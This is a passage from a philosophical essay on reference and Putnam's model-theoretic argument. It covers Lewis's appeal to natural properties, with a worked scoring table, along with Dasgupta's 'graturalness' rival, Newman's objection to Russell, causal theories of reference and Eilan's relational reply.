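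So far, Lewis has not explained that either. He infers that some constraint must exist because Putnam's conclusion is plainly false, and the inference would be just as good if nobody ever discovered the constraint. He also finds it odd that Putnam exempts supernatural constraints. If holding Nana in our hands does not make "Nana" refer to her, he asks, why would it help to grasp her with some sixth sense? Lewis proposes that some things and classes are more eligible to be referred to than others.

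A translator is in an easier position than Lewis's respondent, because the translator can take the usual meanings of "cause" and "cherry" for granted while investigating whether cats or cherries prompt foreign speakers to use a certain word. But the translator has to know to investigate causes, and could not learn this from any number of correctly matched sentences.

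## Lewis's answer: natural properties

Putnam held that his new sense of "cat" seems odd only because of the words we happen to start from. Lewis replies that some starting points are better than others, whoever is speaking. The best ones are natural properties, whose instances objectively resemble one another. Electrons resemble one another in their charge, but the members of an arbitrary collection need not resemble one another at all. Lewis proposes that the correct interpretation of our words is the one that best balances making what we say true with assigning natural properties to our predicates.

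### Better and worse things to refer to

Lewis took the idea from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, who published it in 1980 as advice to realists, though he was not one himself. Merrill's constraint concerns the things we refer to, not what speakers do or how causes connect them to the world. For Merrill, a class is either fit to be referred to or not. Lewis called this fitness eligibility and held that it comes in degrees. He gave the example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in the sentence he was writing, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Although this object is a jumble, he had just referred to it, so it must be eligible to some extent.

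Classes vary in the same way. Lewis ranked the silver things highest, followed by the metal things, the green things, and the grue things. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either observed before a certain future date and green, or not observed before then and blue. Lewis ranked even the grue things far above the countless classes whose members have nothing in common.

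Lewis needed to rank properties because he counted every class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property. He grants, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, that properties in this broad sense mark all the real divisions in the world. But they also mark every other division, and "too much structure is no better than none." Newman had raised the same difficulty about relations.

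Lewis also used natural properties in his account of laws. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he defined the laws of nature as the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity with information. But for any theory, we can invent a predicate F that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. "Everything is F" is then as simple as a theory can be and contains as much information as the original. If we can do this with a complete description of the world, every regularity becomes a law. Lewis prevented this by requiring the system's basic predicates to stand for perfectly natural properties. Putnam's reinterpretations rely on the same freedom to let a word stand for anything, so Lewis could answer them with a remedy he already had.

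### From charge to cats

Lewis was a physicalist who expected physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, and he suggested mass, charge and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks. But people had words for cats and books long before they had any for quark colour, so Lewis has to explain why earlier speakers did not refer to the most natural things. He answers that the correct interpretation is the one that "did best on balance". An interpretation on which medieval farmers talked about quarks would have made nearly everything they said false. Cats and pencils are less natural than quarks but still fairly natural, because chains of definitions connect them to the perfectly natural properties.

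Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, shows how this could work. We start with a language that has predicates for the perfectly natural properties and logical words such as "and", "not" and "every". A property's degree of naturalness is the length of its shortest definition in this language, so a lower number means a more natural property. One way to measure length is to count the connectives. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each has a score of 0, and the property of being both positively charged and one kilogram in mass has a score of 1.

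Longer chains work in the same way. We might define protons by their physical properties, silver atoms as atoms with 47 protons, and silver things as things made of silver atoms. "Metal" needs a longer definition because it covers many elements. Nobody has written out a definition of "cat" in these terms, and it would be very long. But for a random collection of cats, cherries and quarks, we might have to describe the members one by one, which would take far longer.

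This breaks the tie between Putnam's two senses of "cat", because Lewis measures how natural each sense is by defining it in terms of charge and mass, not in either speaker's vocabulary. Williams expects a permuted interpretation to take only slightly longer to spell out than the ordinary one. But even a slight preference for natural referents is enough to decide between the two interpretations, because they make the same sentences true.

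### A worked score

The balance is harder to strike when an unnatural interpretation makes more sentences true. Neither Lewis nor Williams gives a formula for this, but we can use a simple one. Following Williams, we add up the lengths of the definitions of all the words in the language, and then let

score = number of true sentences − w × total length of definitions

where w is the weight we give to naturalness.

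Imagine a language with five predicates, whose speakers accept ten sentences. One of the ten is "Whales are fish". Here are three interpretations:

- The ordinary one makes nine sentences true and has definitions with a total length of 100. "Whales are fish" is false.
- The rearranged one makes all ten true. A permutation of the ordinary interpretation could not do this, because it would preserve the false sentence. So we pair the members of some model of the ten sentences with things in the world, as in Putnam's argument from consistency. The definitions are very long, with a total of 1,100.
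- The fundamental one assigns a perfectly natural property to each predicate. Its definitions have a total length of 0, but only four of the sentences come out true.

| Weight w | Ordinary | Rearranged | Fundamental | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 4 | rearranged |
| 0.0005 | 8.95 | 9.45 | 4 | rearranged |
| 0.001 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 4 | ordinary and rearranged tie |
| 0.01 | 8 | −1 | 4 | ordinary |
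| 0.05 | 4 | −45 | 4 | ordinary and fundamental tie |
| 0.1 | −1 | −100 | 4 | fundamental |

The rearranged interpretation has one more true sentence than the ordinary one but 1,000 more connectives, so it wins if w, the weight on naturalness, is below 1/1,000, and Putnam's problem returns. The fundamental interpretation has five fewer true sentences than the ordinary one but 100 fewer connectives, so it wins if w is above 5/100, which would mean that everyone has always been talking about particle physics. The ordinary interpretation wins when w is between these two values.

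Lewis says that how truth trades off against naturalness is vague. Suppose that any weight w from 0.005 to 0.02 is acceptable. The ordinary interpretation beats the other two throughout this range. A fourth candidate differs from the ordinary interpretation only in applying "fish" to whales too. It makes all ten sentences true, but its more complicated definition of "fish" raises the total length to 180. It beats the ordinary interpretation if w is below 1/80, or 0.0125, and loses if w is above it. The acceptable range includes weights on both sides of 0.0125, so it is indeterminate whether these speakers' word "fish" applies to whales.

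This is the moderate indeterminacy Lewis was willing to accept. The two surviving interpretations agree about nearly everything, and neither lets "fish" refer to cherries. Lewis also left some stranger cases open. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked how we could tell whether a foreign word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Lewis thought rabbit parts were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

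In other cases, naturalness might settle what usage leaves open. In Field's example of Newton's "mass", the two candidates are rest mass and relativistic mass. Williams observes that physicists now use the word for rest mass, which they find more interesting, and that we are inclined to say Newton was talking about rest mass all along. If rest mass is more natural, Lewis's theory can explain why. Similarly, we might rather say that earlier physicists had false beliefs about simultaneity than that they had true beliefs about something uninteresting.

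The formula also leaves open how to measure truth. People can keep adding sentences to their theory without introducing new words. If we count true sentences, the rearranged interpretation gains a point for each new mistake it makes true, while its definitions need not get much longer. With enough mistakes, it will score higher than the ordinary interpretation at any fixed weight. We could avoid this by scoring the proportion of sentences that are true, but then a few important truths might count for less than many trivial ones. "Best balance" is a promising idea, but it does not yet pick out an interpretation.

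### What Newman called absurd

Newman called it absurd to make "importance" a basic quality of the world, and Carnap hoped to treat the foundedness of relations as a matter of logic. Lewis accepts a distinction of this kind as a fact about the world.

Naturalness meets both of Newman's conditions for a favoured class of relations. It applies to unperceived things, since electrons are charged whether or not anyone detects them, and logic does not guarantee that there is a natural relation for every structure. Newman also wanted favoured relations to be scarce, and ranking properties and relations by definition length makes them scarce. Acquaintance among four people had only eleven possible structures, but among ten people it has 12,005,168. If there are finitely many perfectly natural properties and relations, then only finitely many definitions have, say, four connectives or fewer, and adding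 more people does not increase their number. In a large enough domain, most structures will therefore have no relation that is natural to that degree, so it is a substantial claim that some relation of that degree has the structure W.

Grading relations by naturalness also keeps definitions from expanding the privileged class until it includes every relation again, as could happen with the restricted Ramsey sentence. Lewis lets us define any relation we like, but the longer its definition, the less natural he counts it.

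None of this helps Russell, because knowing that a relation is natural is not knowing its structure. Nor does it answer the charge of absurdity. Putnam called Lewis's elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and said they were contrary to physicalism. Lewis thought the opposite, because physicists claim to discover which properties are special. His example was the discovery that neutrinos are not all alike. He pointed out that everyone already knew that different neutrinos belong to different classes, as any two things do. Physicists discovered that some natural property distinguishes some neutrinos from others. Lewis asked how a philosopher who thinks all things are equally similar would describe this discovery.

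The sceptics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* would probably answer that the property matters to physicists, and that Lewis has projected physicists' interests onto the world. That description of the neutrino case is possible but strained, since physicists did not expect this property and had to change their theories to accommodate it. Newman was wrong to dismiss the idea so quickly. However, the example supports a distinction only among the properties of physics, and extending it to properties such as being a cat or a pencil would take much more argument.

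### Words far from physics

Williams doubts that we can define ordinary things in terms of microphysics. He does not know what it would be to define shoes, string and sealing wax that way. Lewis needs such definitions to exist, and he also needs their lengths to fall in the right order. If the shortest definition of "shoe" contains millions of connectives, a small change in how we measure length could make the definition of something else shorter.

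Williams considers three repairs. One is to say that perfectly natural properties also occur in biology and geology, wherever there are laws and genuine similarities. The chains of definitions would then be shorter, though we would still need definitions for artefacts and for many everyday verbs. It would also be hard to exclude psychology and semantics. If they are sciences too, reference may itself be a perfectly natural relation, and then we would not have explained it in other terms.

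We could instead give up definitions and take "more natural than" as basic. Green is more natural than grue, whatever either has to do with quarks. But Lewis has to compare whole interpretations, and comparisons of single properties may not add up. Williams imagines three interpretations, A, B and C, of the words "rock", "tree" and "human", and ranks the properties they assign to each word:

| Word | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
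|---|---|---|---|
| "Rock" | A | B | C |
| "Tree" | B | C | A |
| "Human" | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Elections can produce the same kind of cycle. If we had numerical lengths, we could add them up, but a ranking alone has no numbers to add.

The last repair measures the length of definitions in an ordinary language such as English, so "cat" and "shoe" would have very short ones. But suppose French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than English speakers call green. Then "vert" presumably has a slightly bluer meaning, but a theory that favours properties with English names would assign it a meaning closer to green. There is also no reason why English should determine the meanings of French words, or of words used by creatures in an environment quite unlike ours.

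Even if we could measure the length of every definition, the shortest ones might give the wrong referents. Williams raised this objection in 2007, and Weatherson describes it in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. We can interpret every sentence that speakers accept as a truth about a certain mathematical model, whose parts may be very natural. This interpretation may well have the highest score, even though it makes "The beer is in the fridge" a statement of mathematics.

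Weatherson replies that people's actions make no sense on this interpretation. When O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. It is hard to see why a fact about a mathematical model would lead him to do that. Someone suggested to Weatherson that the walk might itself be a remark in a complicated sign language, a sensible reply to O'Leary's mathematics. Weatherson answered that he and his family, including an infant, had once left Lower Manhattan after the mayor announced an evacuation ahead of a hurricane, and that nobody would go to that trouble to make a mathematical remark to someone who could not see it.

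This reply succeeds, but it abandons the simple balance of truth and naturalness. The mathematical interpretation does well on both, but we reject it because it does not fit what speakers believe, want and do.

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, worries that words might acquire secret meanings. He introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration alone are a much more natural class, so on Lewis's theory "poiu" might come to mean just them without anyone knowing. A defender can reply that we stipulated the meaning of "poiu", so an interpretation that excludes the number 7 makes our stipulation false, and that Lewis himself counts "grue" as a word of our language. But the stipulation is only one sentence, and in the formula above a big enough difference in length outweighs any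 single sentence. The defender therefore has to treat stipulations as special, which makes meaning depend on speakers' intentions again. Chalmers finds the idea of reference magnets (things that attract our words because they are natural) interesting, but he sees little reason to accept versions on which the world fixes what we mean largely independently of our minds.

### How we could know what is natural

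The philosophers Tim Button and Jared Warren have asked how we could tell which properties are natural. If we can't, we may be unable to tell what our words refer to, even if Lewis is right.

Lewis's theory does not require speakers to know which properties are natural. The ancient Romans could refer to cats without having heard of charge or quarks. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, finds it strange that physics should have helped to fix what their words meant, but that does not make the theory inconsistent. Lewis says that physicists discover the natural properties and the laws together. They accept quark colours, for example, because they can find no satisfactory system of laws without them.

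For ordinary properties, a defender can point to induction. We have seen many emeralds, all green, and we expect the rest to be green too. But our evidence fits "All emeralds are grue" equally well, and that would make the emeralds nobody observes before the date blue. Weatherson argues that some properties must be better suited to induction than others, because otherwise our evidence would equally support the next emerald being green, blue, red or purple, and we would never learn anything about unobserved things. So anyone who trusts induction already assumes that we can recognise the suitable properties well enough.

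The reply is good as far as it goes, but Weatherson thinks the properties suited to induction are not always the ones physics counts as natural. We generalise easily about colours, though things of the same colour may have little else in common. Being an electron is highly natural, but people who did not know this would have no special reason to generalise from one electron to the next. If meaning depends on suitability for induction, we can explain how we know about it, but the chains of definitions from charge and mass no longer help to fix meaning. A sceptic can add that trusting induction commits us only to treating some hypotheses as better than others, and not to the claim that our words tend to refer to the better properties.

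### Whether Lewis believed it

Schwarz doubts that Lewis held the theory. In most of his writings, Lewis explained language through conventions. English speakers try to say "It's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect this of one another. A grammar assigns values to individual words to systematise the conditions under which people may utter whole sentences. As Schwarz reads him, Lewis did not mind if several grammars did this equally well, and saw no further question about which was the real one.

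Schwarz also thinks the theory in the 1984 paper is too bad for Lewis to have believed it. A community might have a language with only three sentences, for rain, snow and sunshine, and its whole theory at some moment might be "It's snowing". Almost any interpretation that makes that sentence true would satisfy the theory, and preferring natural referents would not narrow the options much. Yet the community could use its sentences perfectly well to talk about the weather.

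According to Schwarz, Lewis used naturalness in his account of thought. When Mary orders mushroom soup, we say she wants mushroom soup. But her behaviour and everything she has seen fit equally well with her wanting mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when unobserved. Lewis ruled out such interpretations partly because they are unnatural. Naturalness affects language only indirectly, through the beliefs and expectations behind our conventions. At the start of the 1984 paper, Lewis says that it would be better to begin with thought, but that this would "relocate, rather than avoid, the problem".

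Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree, arguing that Lewis meant what he wrote. On their reading, conventions determine when sentences are true but leave open what the individual words refer to, and naturalness then determines that. They quote letters in which Lewis says that privileging some properties would supply the constraints on reference needed to answer Putnam's argument. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz replies that the letters fit his reading too. In one from 1988, Lewis says he joins Putnam in ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language. Schwarz admits that the strongest evidence against him is a footnote in "Many, but Almost One", which his critics do not mention. There Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought", and he cited the 1984 paper.

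Weatherson takes a middle position. He thinks naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe. Since we should interpret people as reasonable where we can, naturalness also affects what they believe, and through their beliefs what their sentences mean. A woman who has seen many green emeralds says, "All emeralds are green." If "green" meant grue, her evidence would not support her claim. We should not attribute such a belief to her without need, so "green" means green. Weatherson says that a predicate usually means the most natural property that fits how people apply it, but this is a rule of thumb for everyday questions, not Lewis's theory.

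Williams sees more continuity. In 1975, Lewis had said that the meanings of words depend on which grammar is best, and he worried that this was not objective. Natural properties later gave him an objective measure of a theory's simplicity. On this view, Lewis in the 1980s applied his new account of simplicity to his old idea about grammars, rather than adding a new rule about reference.

Weatherson's reading seems to me the best supported, because it explains both why Lewis kept saying that meaning needs natural properties and why he warned that Putnam had framed the problem badly. But it doesn't fully explain reference. Interpreting people as reasonable helps to settle what whole sentences mean, and a permutation can change what every word refers to without changing when any sentence is true. To explain why "cat" refers to cats, we still need the direct preference for natural referents,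 or something like the best grammar Williams describes.

### Graturalness

In a January 2026 draft, Shamik Dasgupta argues that natural properties alone cannot fix what human terms mean, because naturalness has a rival, which he calls "graturalness", that fixes a rival reference relation. Lewis therefore also needs an irreducible norm that favours one over the other.

We can build such a rival from a permutation that swaps each cat with a different cherry and leaves everything else alone. For each natural property P, a thing has the property P* exactly when the permutation maps it to something that has P. For example, a cherry has the starred version of "has a mass of four kilograms" if it is swapped with a four-kilogram cat. We do the same for relations, and call the starred properties and relations gratural.

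If we put a star on every basic predicate in the definition of "cat" in natural terms, we get a definition of the cherries that are swapped with cats. The new definition is the same length as the old one, because "and", "not" and "every" are unchanged. Those cherries are therefore as close to the gratural properties as cats are to the natural ones.

In the earlier example, the ordinary interpretation's definitions had a total length of 100. Suppose the permuted interpretation's definitions have a total length of 600 when we measure from natural properties. Both interpretations make nine sentences true, so with w = 0.01 the ordinary one scores 8 and the permuted one 3. If we measure from gratural properties, the scores are reversed. Scoring from natural properties therefore gives a relation on which "cat" refers to cats, while scoring from gratural properties gives a different relation, which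 we can call reference*, on which "cat" refers* to cherries.

Graturalness is itself gratural and naturalness is not, so it doesn't help to reply that naturalness is itself natural and graturalness is not. Graturalness is also a second constraint, rather than a mere reinterpretation of the word "natural". Dasgupta can accept Lewis's answer to "just more theory", because each interpretation conforms to one of the two constraints.

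Williams had discussed a similar pair of theories in 2010. Sensible Sandy ranks interpretations by naturalness, and Crazy Cate ranks them by a permuted version of it. They disagree about what every name refers to but agree about when every sentence is true. Williams applies an argument that Field had made about causal theories of reference. On this argument, we use "reference" to mean Sandy's relation, so Cate is describing a different relation. But if a theory of meaning only has to give sentences the right truth conditions, we could have used Cate's relation instead, and the choice between them would be an arbitrary convention.

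Some conventions are better than others. For example, a rule that made drivers change sides of the road at midday could work in principle, but it would cause many accidents. Williams suggests that Cate's theory is perverse in a similar way, because it is more complicated than Sandy's and attributes needlessly complicated thoughts to speakers. But he measures complexity by definitions in natural terms, and Cate will measure it by definitions in her own terms. So Williams turns to Ted Sider, who holds that we ought to believe truths and to believe them in terms that match the world's own divisions. If Sider is right, Sandy's theory really is better. Sider's norm is the kind that Dasgupta says Lewis needs.

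Lewis might hope he already had such a norm. He thought it reasonable to expect unseen emeralds to be green and unreasonable to expect them to be grue, and Weatherson attributes to him the view that some facts about what is reasonable have no deeper explanation. But this norm cannot decide between Sandy and Cate. It governs which claims about the world to believe on given evidence, and "All emeralds are green" expresses the same claim on both interpretations, in the sense that it is true in the same circumstances. Preferring Sandy's theory requires a norm about the words or concepts we use to make the claim, and someone could accept all our inductions but reject that norm.

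If there are natural properties, and reference is the relation Lewis describes, then "cat" refers to cats, even though reference* also exists. So Newman's original result does not return, and what we say can still be false however many things there are in the world.

Newman's complaint about "importance" returns, however. He pointed out that we learn nothing by calling a relation "causal continuity" if all we know about it is its structure. Lewis's ranking of properties also has a structure, and the gratural ranking has exactly the same one. So Lewis cannot say what is special about naturalness by describing how it orders properties or selects interpretations. He has to say that naturalness itself matters. Newman would have wanted to know why, and if Dasgupta is right, Lewis has no further reason to give.

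## Causal contact as the anchor

Newman's own remedy was to propose that we know one relation between unperceived events directly, a causal one, and that whatever else we know about them is structure. This did not involve ranking properties. Many later philosophers have also relied on causes to connect our words with particular things.

### One relation known directly

Newman called his relation "causal proximity". It holds, roughly, between events that overlap or happen near each other in space and time. On the amended theory, we understand what it means for events to be related in this way even when nobody perceives them. We can then infer the structure that causal proximity gives to the unperceived world.

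Specifying causal proximity as the relation blocks Newman's proof, which requires the freedom to choose any relation. For example, a gun fires, a sound wave crosses a field, an eardrum vibrates, and someone hears a bang. For any four events, some relation arranges them in a chain, but the claim that causal proximity arranges these four in a chain could be false, since only 12 of the 64 possible patterns of links among four things are chains. Whether matter consists of atoms also becomes a real question again, because we can ask whether causal proximity groups unperceived events as stations group the passages of the Underground.

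The bang is a percept, so we can use it to identify the other three events. The vibration is one step away from it, the wave two steps and the firing three. Real events have countless neighbours, so a usable description would need much more structure than a number of steps. But we would still start from a percept and follow causal proximity along a described route.

Newman thought structure might describe a great deal once the relation was fixed. *Logic, Topology and Physics* (Grattan-Guinness 2012) prints a letter from that September in which Newman imagines space-time as a pattern of points grouped in fives, where the points are electrons, protons and quanta at an instant. A periodic process might then be an arrangement that recurs after a certain number of groups. But he added that some physical property would still have to correspond to belonging to the same group.

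Newman himself described problems with this remedy. "Causal proximity" lacks the exact definition that "structure" has. Presumably we first meet the relation in pairs of percepts, and must then extend the idea to the inside of an atom. Phenomenalists avoid this difficulty because they believe only in percepts, and other people's percepts are at least familiar in kind. It is also hard to say where direct knowledge should stop. If we know one non-structural thing about the unperceived world, an idealist may ask why we do not know others. Newman claimed only that Russell needed the amendment, not that it was true.

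By the end of May, Newman had come to doubt the appeal to causal proximity, telling Russell that its meaning for unperceived events did not seem sufficiently assured. He preferred to start from things happening one after another in the same place. He thought he directly grasped what it was for unperceived things to happen in succession, but knew spatial separation only through the qualities of his percepts. He did not know whether succession was enough to make a world.

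### Russell's letter

Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928, after reading the article "with great interest and some dismay". He conceded that his statements that we know only the structure of the physical world were "either false or trivial", and was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events could be co-punctual. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini 2018) gives the definition from *The Analysis of Matter*, which is that five events are co-punctual when they all share a region. Russell had even assumed that one could cross the universe in a finite number of steps, each between overlapping events.

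Russell thought we can perceive co-punctuality among percepts, so it looks like the directly known relation that Newman had asked for. But Russell had not yet worked out how far it would protect him from Newman's criticisms or make his metaphysics less plausible. According to Grattan-Guinness, he never published a reply.

Some scholars think Russell did not need one. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that Newman had only exposed an ambiguity, which Russell could already resolve because he held that we perceive some relations. Landini argues that Russell admitted only to knowing that different percepts have different causes, and still claimed no knowledge of how those causes are related. But the steps across the universe run mostly through events nobody perceives, so Russell does seem to claim in the letter that we know a relation among them.

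Landini also suspects that a "not" is missing from Russell's remark that a claim about the number of things is less trivial if the number is finite. If there are infinitely many events, their number does not determine how a well-ordering arranges them. (A well-ordering is a linear order in which every non-empty group has a first member.) Russell may have had this in mind, but it does not answer Newman, whose construction supplies a relation for each possible arrangement.

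This does not answer Demopoulos and Friedman's complaint that Russell never explained how we come to know such a relation. They conclude that either he had no good reason in 1927 for restricting our knowledge to structure, or his later theory, which drops the restriction, has a gap.

They knew of no later work in which Russell discussed the puzzle, but Grattan-Guinness finds that he returned to it in *Human Knowledge* (1948), without naming Newman. There Russell held that a claim about the geometry of space-time has substantial empirical content only if the relation that orders events comes from experience. He suggested contiguity or compresence as that relation. Two parts of a person's body are contiguous if touches on them feel as though they are in almost the same place. Two events are compresent if they are related as two simultaneous parts of one experience are.

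This does not close the gap. Nobody feels a touch on an electron, so the definition of contiguity does not apply to electrons. The definition of compresence depends on the words "in the way". Many relations agree with overlap wherever percepts are concerned and differ from it among unperceived events, so we cannot learn from our experience of percepts which of them extends the relation we know to unperceived events. If overlap is a natural relation and the others are not, naturalness could single it out, but Russell had no doctrine of natural relations.

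### Causes and descriptions of causes

Causal theories of reference require only that the relation connecting a word to its referent exists, not that anyone knows what it is. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, parents name a baby, other people hear the name, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. The name refers to the person at the start of this chain, even if a later speaker believes almost nothing true about that person.

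Putnam argued for something similar in the early 1970s, before he turned against metaphysical realism. As the philosopher Panu Raatikainen explains, Putnam pointed out that most people learn "elm" or "gold" without learning to recognise elms or gold reliably, and still refer to them. This idea also helps in comparing scientific theories, because two physicists who describe electrons quite differently can both be talking about electrons if both their uses of the word are causally connected to electrons. Raatikainen notes that some philosophers of science welcomed the idea and many others criticised it.

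Some critics prefer causal descriptivism, which is easy to confuse with a causal theory. On a causal theory, my word "beech" refers to beeches because beeches are causally connected with my use of it. On causal descriptivism, it refers to whatever fits a description I associate with it, such as "the trees that are the causal source of my word 'beech'". Putnam can reinterpret the words "causal source" so that lamp posts fit the description, but he cannot reinterpret the connection itself. Michael Devitt had defended a causal theory against Putnam in this way, and Lewis generalised his reply. Lewis advised causal theorists not to replace their theory with causal descriptivism.

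Lewis made that trade himself. He thought causal theories often work, but less reliably than their supporters believe. Kripke had mentioned the awkward case of "Santa Claus", a name that traces back to a medieval saint although we now use it for a fictional character. A description can combine causal and other conditions, and give more weight to whichever suits the case. Lewis added that where a causal theory works, the matching description works too, as even Kripke grudgingly admitted. But a description cannot answer Putnam's argument, so Lewis had to rely on naturalness for that.

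Lewis gave up more than he needed to. He also mentions a more modest causal constraint, which would rule out some interpretations and leave the choice among the rest to descriptions. The "Santa Claus" example shows that causal history does not decide every case, but causal history could still rule out some interpretations.

Even a genuine causal constraint faces the challenge that Dasgupta put to Lewis. Causation also has a starred counterpart, which links cherries to our uses of "cat", so a causal theorist has to hold that only causation itself matters to reference.

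Putnam rejected causation as an answer to his paradox, but he used a causal theory for another purpose in *Reason, Truth and History*. He imagined brains in a vat that have never had any contact with the world outside it. Such a brain may think the words "I am in Vienna", but its "Vienna" does not refer to the city, because nothing connects the two. Lewis suggests that the word refers to the part of a computer program that causes the brain to use it, so the thought may even be true. The brain's beliefs could have exactly the same structure as ours and still be about different things. But the program reaches the brain through electrical signals, and the causal theory does not yet explain why the word does not refer to those.

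### Which link in the chain

A farmer looks over a gate and says "pig". Light has bounced off the animal into the farmer's eye, the lens has formed an image on the retina, and signals have travelled from there to the brain. The animal, the light and the image all helped to cause the word, so if "pig" refers to whatever causes people to say it, it could refer to any of them. Russell described an argument by physiologists that what we see cannot belong to the outer world, because it changes with our nerves and sense organs. That argument favours the later causes.

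A single utterance gives us no way to choose, but we can vary the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Animal | Light at the eye | Image | What the farmer says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig across the field at noon | pig | bright | small | "pig" |
| The same pig at the gate at dusk | pig | dim and reddish | large | "pig" |
| The same pig grunting in a dark sty | pig | none | none | "pig" |
| A painted board across the field at noon | none | bright | small | "pig", withdrawn after a closer look |

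The light and the image change from row to row, but the farmer keeps saying "pig". In the last row they are much the same as in the first, but there is no animal, and the farmer takes the word back. So whether he stands by the word depends on whether the animal is there.

The philosopher Tyler Burge gives a similar role to perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a thing's size, shape or colour as the same while the stimulation it produces varies. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* quotes his view that a perceptual system comes to represent a world beyond itself by exercising constancies, provided it has suitable background relations to its surroundings.

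Varying the circumstances does not fully settle what "pig" refers to. We could collect all the images, grunts and smells that pigs produce into one class, and the word would correlate with that class about as well as with pigs. The class is a miscellany, which is a reason to prefer the animal if naturalness counts. Earlier causes are also difficult to exclude, since without the pig's mother there would have been no pig to see. Speakers' behavior helps here. When the farmer hears that the pig is in the sty, he takes the feed there, although the pig's mother may be miles away or dead.

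### Which kind of animal

Suppose we know that "pig" refers to animals like the one in the field. That animal is a pig, but it is also a mammal, a pink thing and a Large White (a breed of pig). Whenever the animal causes someone to say "pig", a mammal and a pink thing also cause them to say it.

We can rule out some of these kinds by asking which differences would have changed the farmer's response. He would not have said "pig" if the animal had been a cow, so the word does not apply to all mammals. He would still have said it if the animal had been a black pig, so the word is not restricted to pink things or Large Whites. Unfortunately, this test does not rule out good models of pigs, because the farmer at the gate is responding to the animal's shape and snout, which a good model also has. To exclude models from the word's extension, we have to count the farmer's second thoughts as better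 evidence than his first.

Past encounters also leave open whether the word applies to things the speakers have not encountered. Suppose these speakers have called domestic pigs "pigs", have refused the word to cows and sheep, and have never met a wild boar, a warthog or a peccary. The word's extension could include or exclude each of those three kinds, so 2³ = 8 extensions fit everything that has happened so far. None of the three has caused any of the speakers' utterances, so a list of causes cannot determine which extension is correct.

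Kripke and Putnam would say that the word applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples. This is a reasonable answer for gold. For pigs, the answer depends on how alike two animals must be to share a nature. Wild boar interbreed with domestic pigs, warthogs belong to the same family, and peccaries belong to a neighbouring one. Raatikainen reports an objection by the philosophers Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss that the theory depends on a view of natural kinds that most philosophers of science reject. Some of the eight extensions might be better than others because they are more natural, or because they fit the speakers' own practice, such as whether they would call a boar a pig on meeting one or would ask a zoologist. If two extensions are still equally good, the word is indeterminate in the moderate way that Lewis accepted.

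### Eilan's reply

Eilan (2013), in *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*, applies Newman's objection to every theory on which perceiving a thing consists in having an experience that the thing causes. She argues that if such a theory is true, we must give up at least one of three claims: that mind-independent objects make our perceptual judgements true or false, that the concepts in those judgements refer to intrinsic properties of the objects, and that experience gives us knowledge of these properties.

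*Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* develops the argument with the judgement "There is a rectangular red table in front of me". A sceptic asks how you know that you are seeing redness and not some other property that fits the same structural description. The natural answer is that redness is there before you. But a causal theorist treats the experience and the table as separate, and something with the other property could have caused exactly the same experience, so nothing in the experience rules that property out.

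The paper compares this with blindsight. Some people with brain damage report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet do better than chance at guessing the orientation of lines there, and apparently some colours. They cannot reply "that one" when asked which property they are guessing about, because they are not aware of anything to point to. On the causal theory, ordinary perceivers are no better able to answer the sceptic.

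Eilan therefore gives up the causal theory. On her relational view, the table is part of the experience of seeing it, not a separate cause. She borrows Russell's notion of acquaintance, a direct relation between a person and an object that comes before any judgement, but applies it to tables and their properties instead of sense-data. Because the property is itself part of the experience, a structural equivalent cannot take its place.

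If this is right, perception gives a word a particular property to stand for, which structure alone cannot do. It also settles which link in the causal chain is meant, since the farmer sees the pig and not the light or the image. But two pigs may look exactly alike, and we then need to explain why one of them, and not the other, is part of the farmer's experience. The obvious answer is that the light came from that one, which is a causal fact. We also cannot work out from acquaintance with an animal's colour and shape whether "pig" covers wild boar.

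The paper also considers a rival answer on Burge's behalf. In this answer, nature contains real divisions between properties, our senses evolved to respond to them, and these causal links determine what our perceptual concepts refer to. The paper notes that this combines two of Lewis's suggestions, causes and natural properties, and accepts that it formally answers the sceptic. It objects only that we do not seem to need such a roundabout answer when the table is in plain view. That may be true of tables, but nobody is acquainted with a radium atom, and for unperceived things the roundabout answer may be the only one available.

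### Unperceived things

In the earlier example of three clicks from a speck of three radium atoms and six chlorine atoms, "triggers" still had 504 possible extensions when only atoms in the speck could be triggers. If "triggers" must stand for the causal relation itself, only one extension remains, which matches each click with the radium atom that produced it. Causal contact does this without appealing to naturalness, provided that we have settled which link in the causal chain is meant. The decaying atom emits a particle that disturbs the gas in the counter, and both the particle and the disturbance are also causes of the click.

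The causal relation singles out exactly the radium atoms only because all three had decayed. Suppose the speck contained ten radium atoms, of which three had decayed so far. The relation would still single out the same three, but "radium" should apply to all ten. The other seven have not yet caused a click, and neither have the six chlorine atoms beside them. To include the seven and leave out the six, we need to know what makes an atom the same kind as the three, and we can't learn that from any list of what caused the clicks.

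## Matching neural networks by structure: when it is empty and when it works

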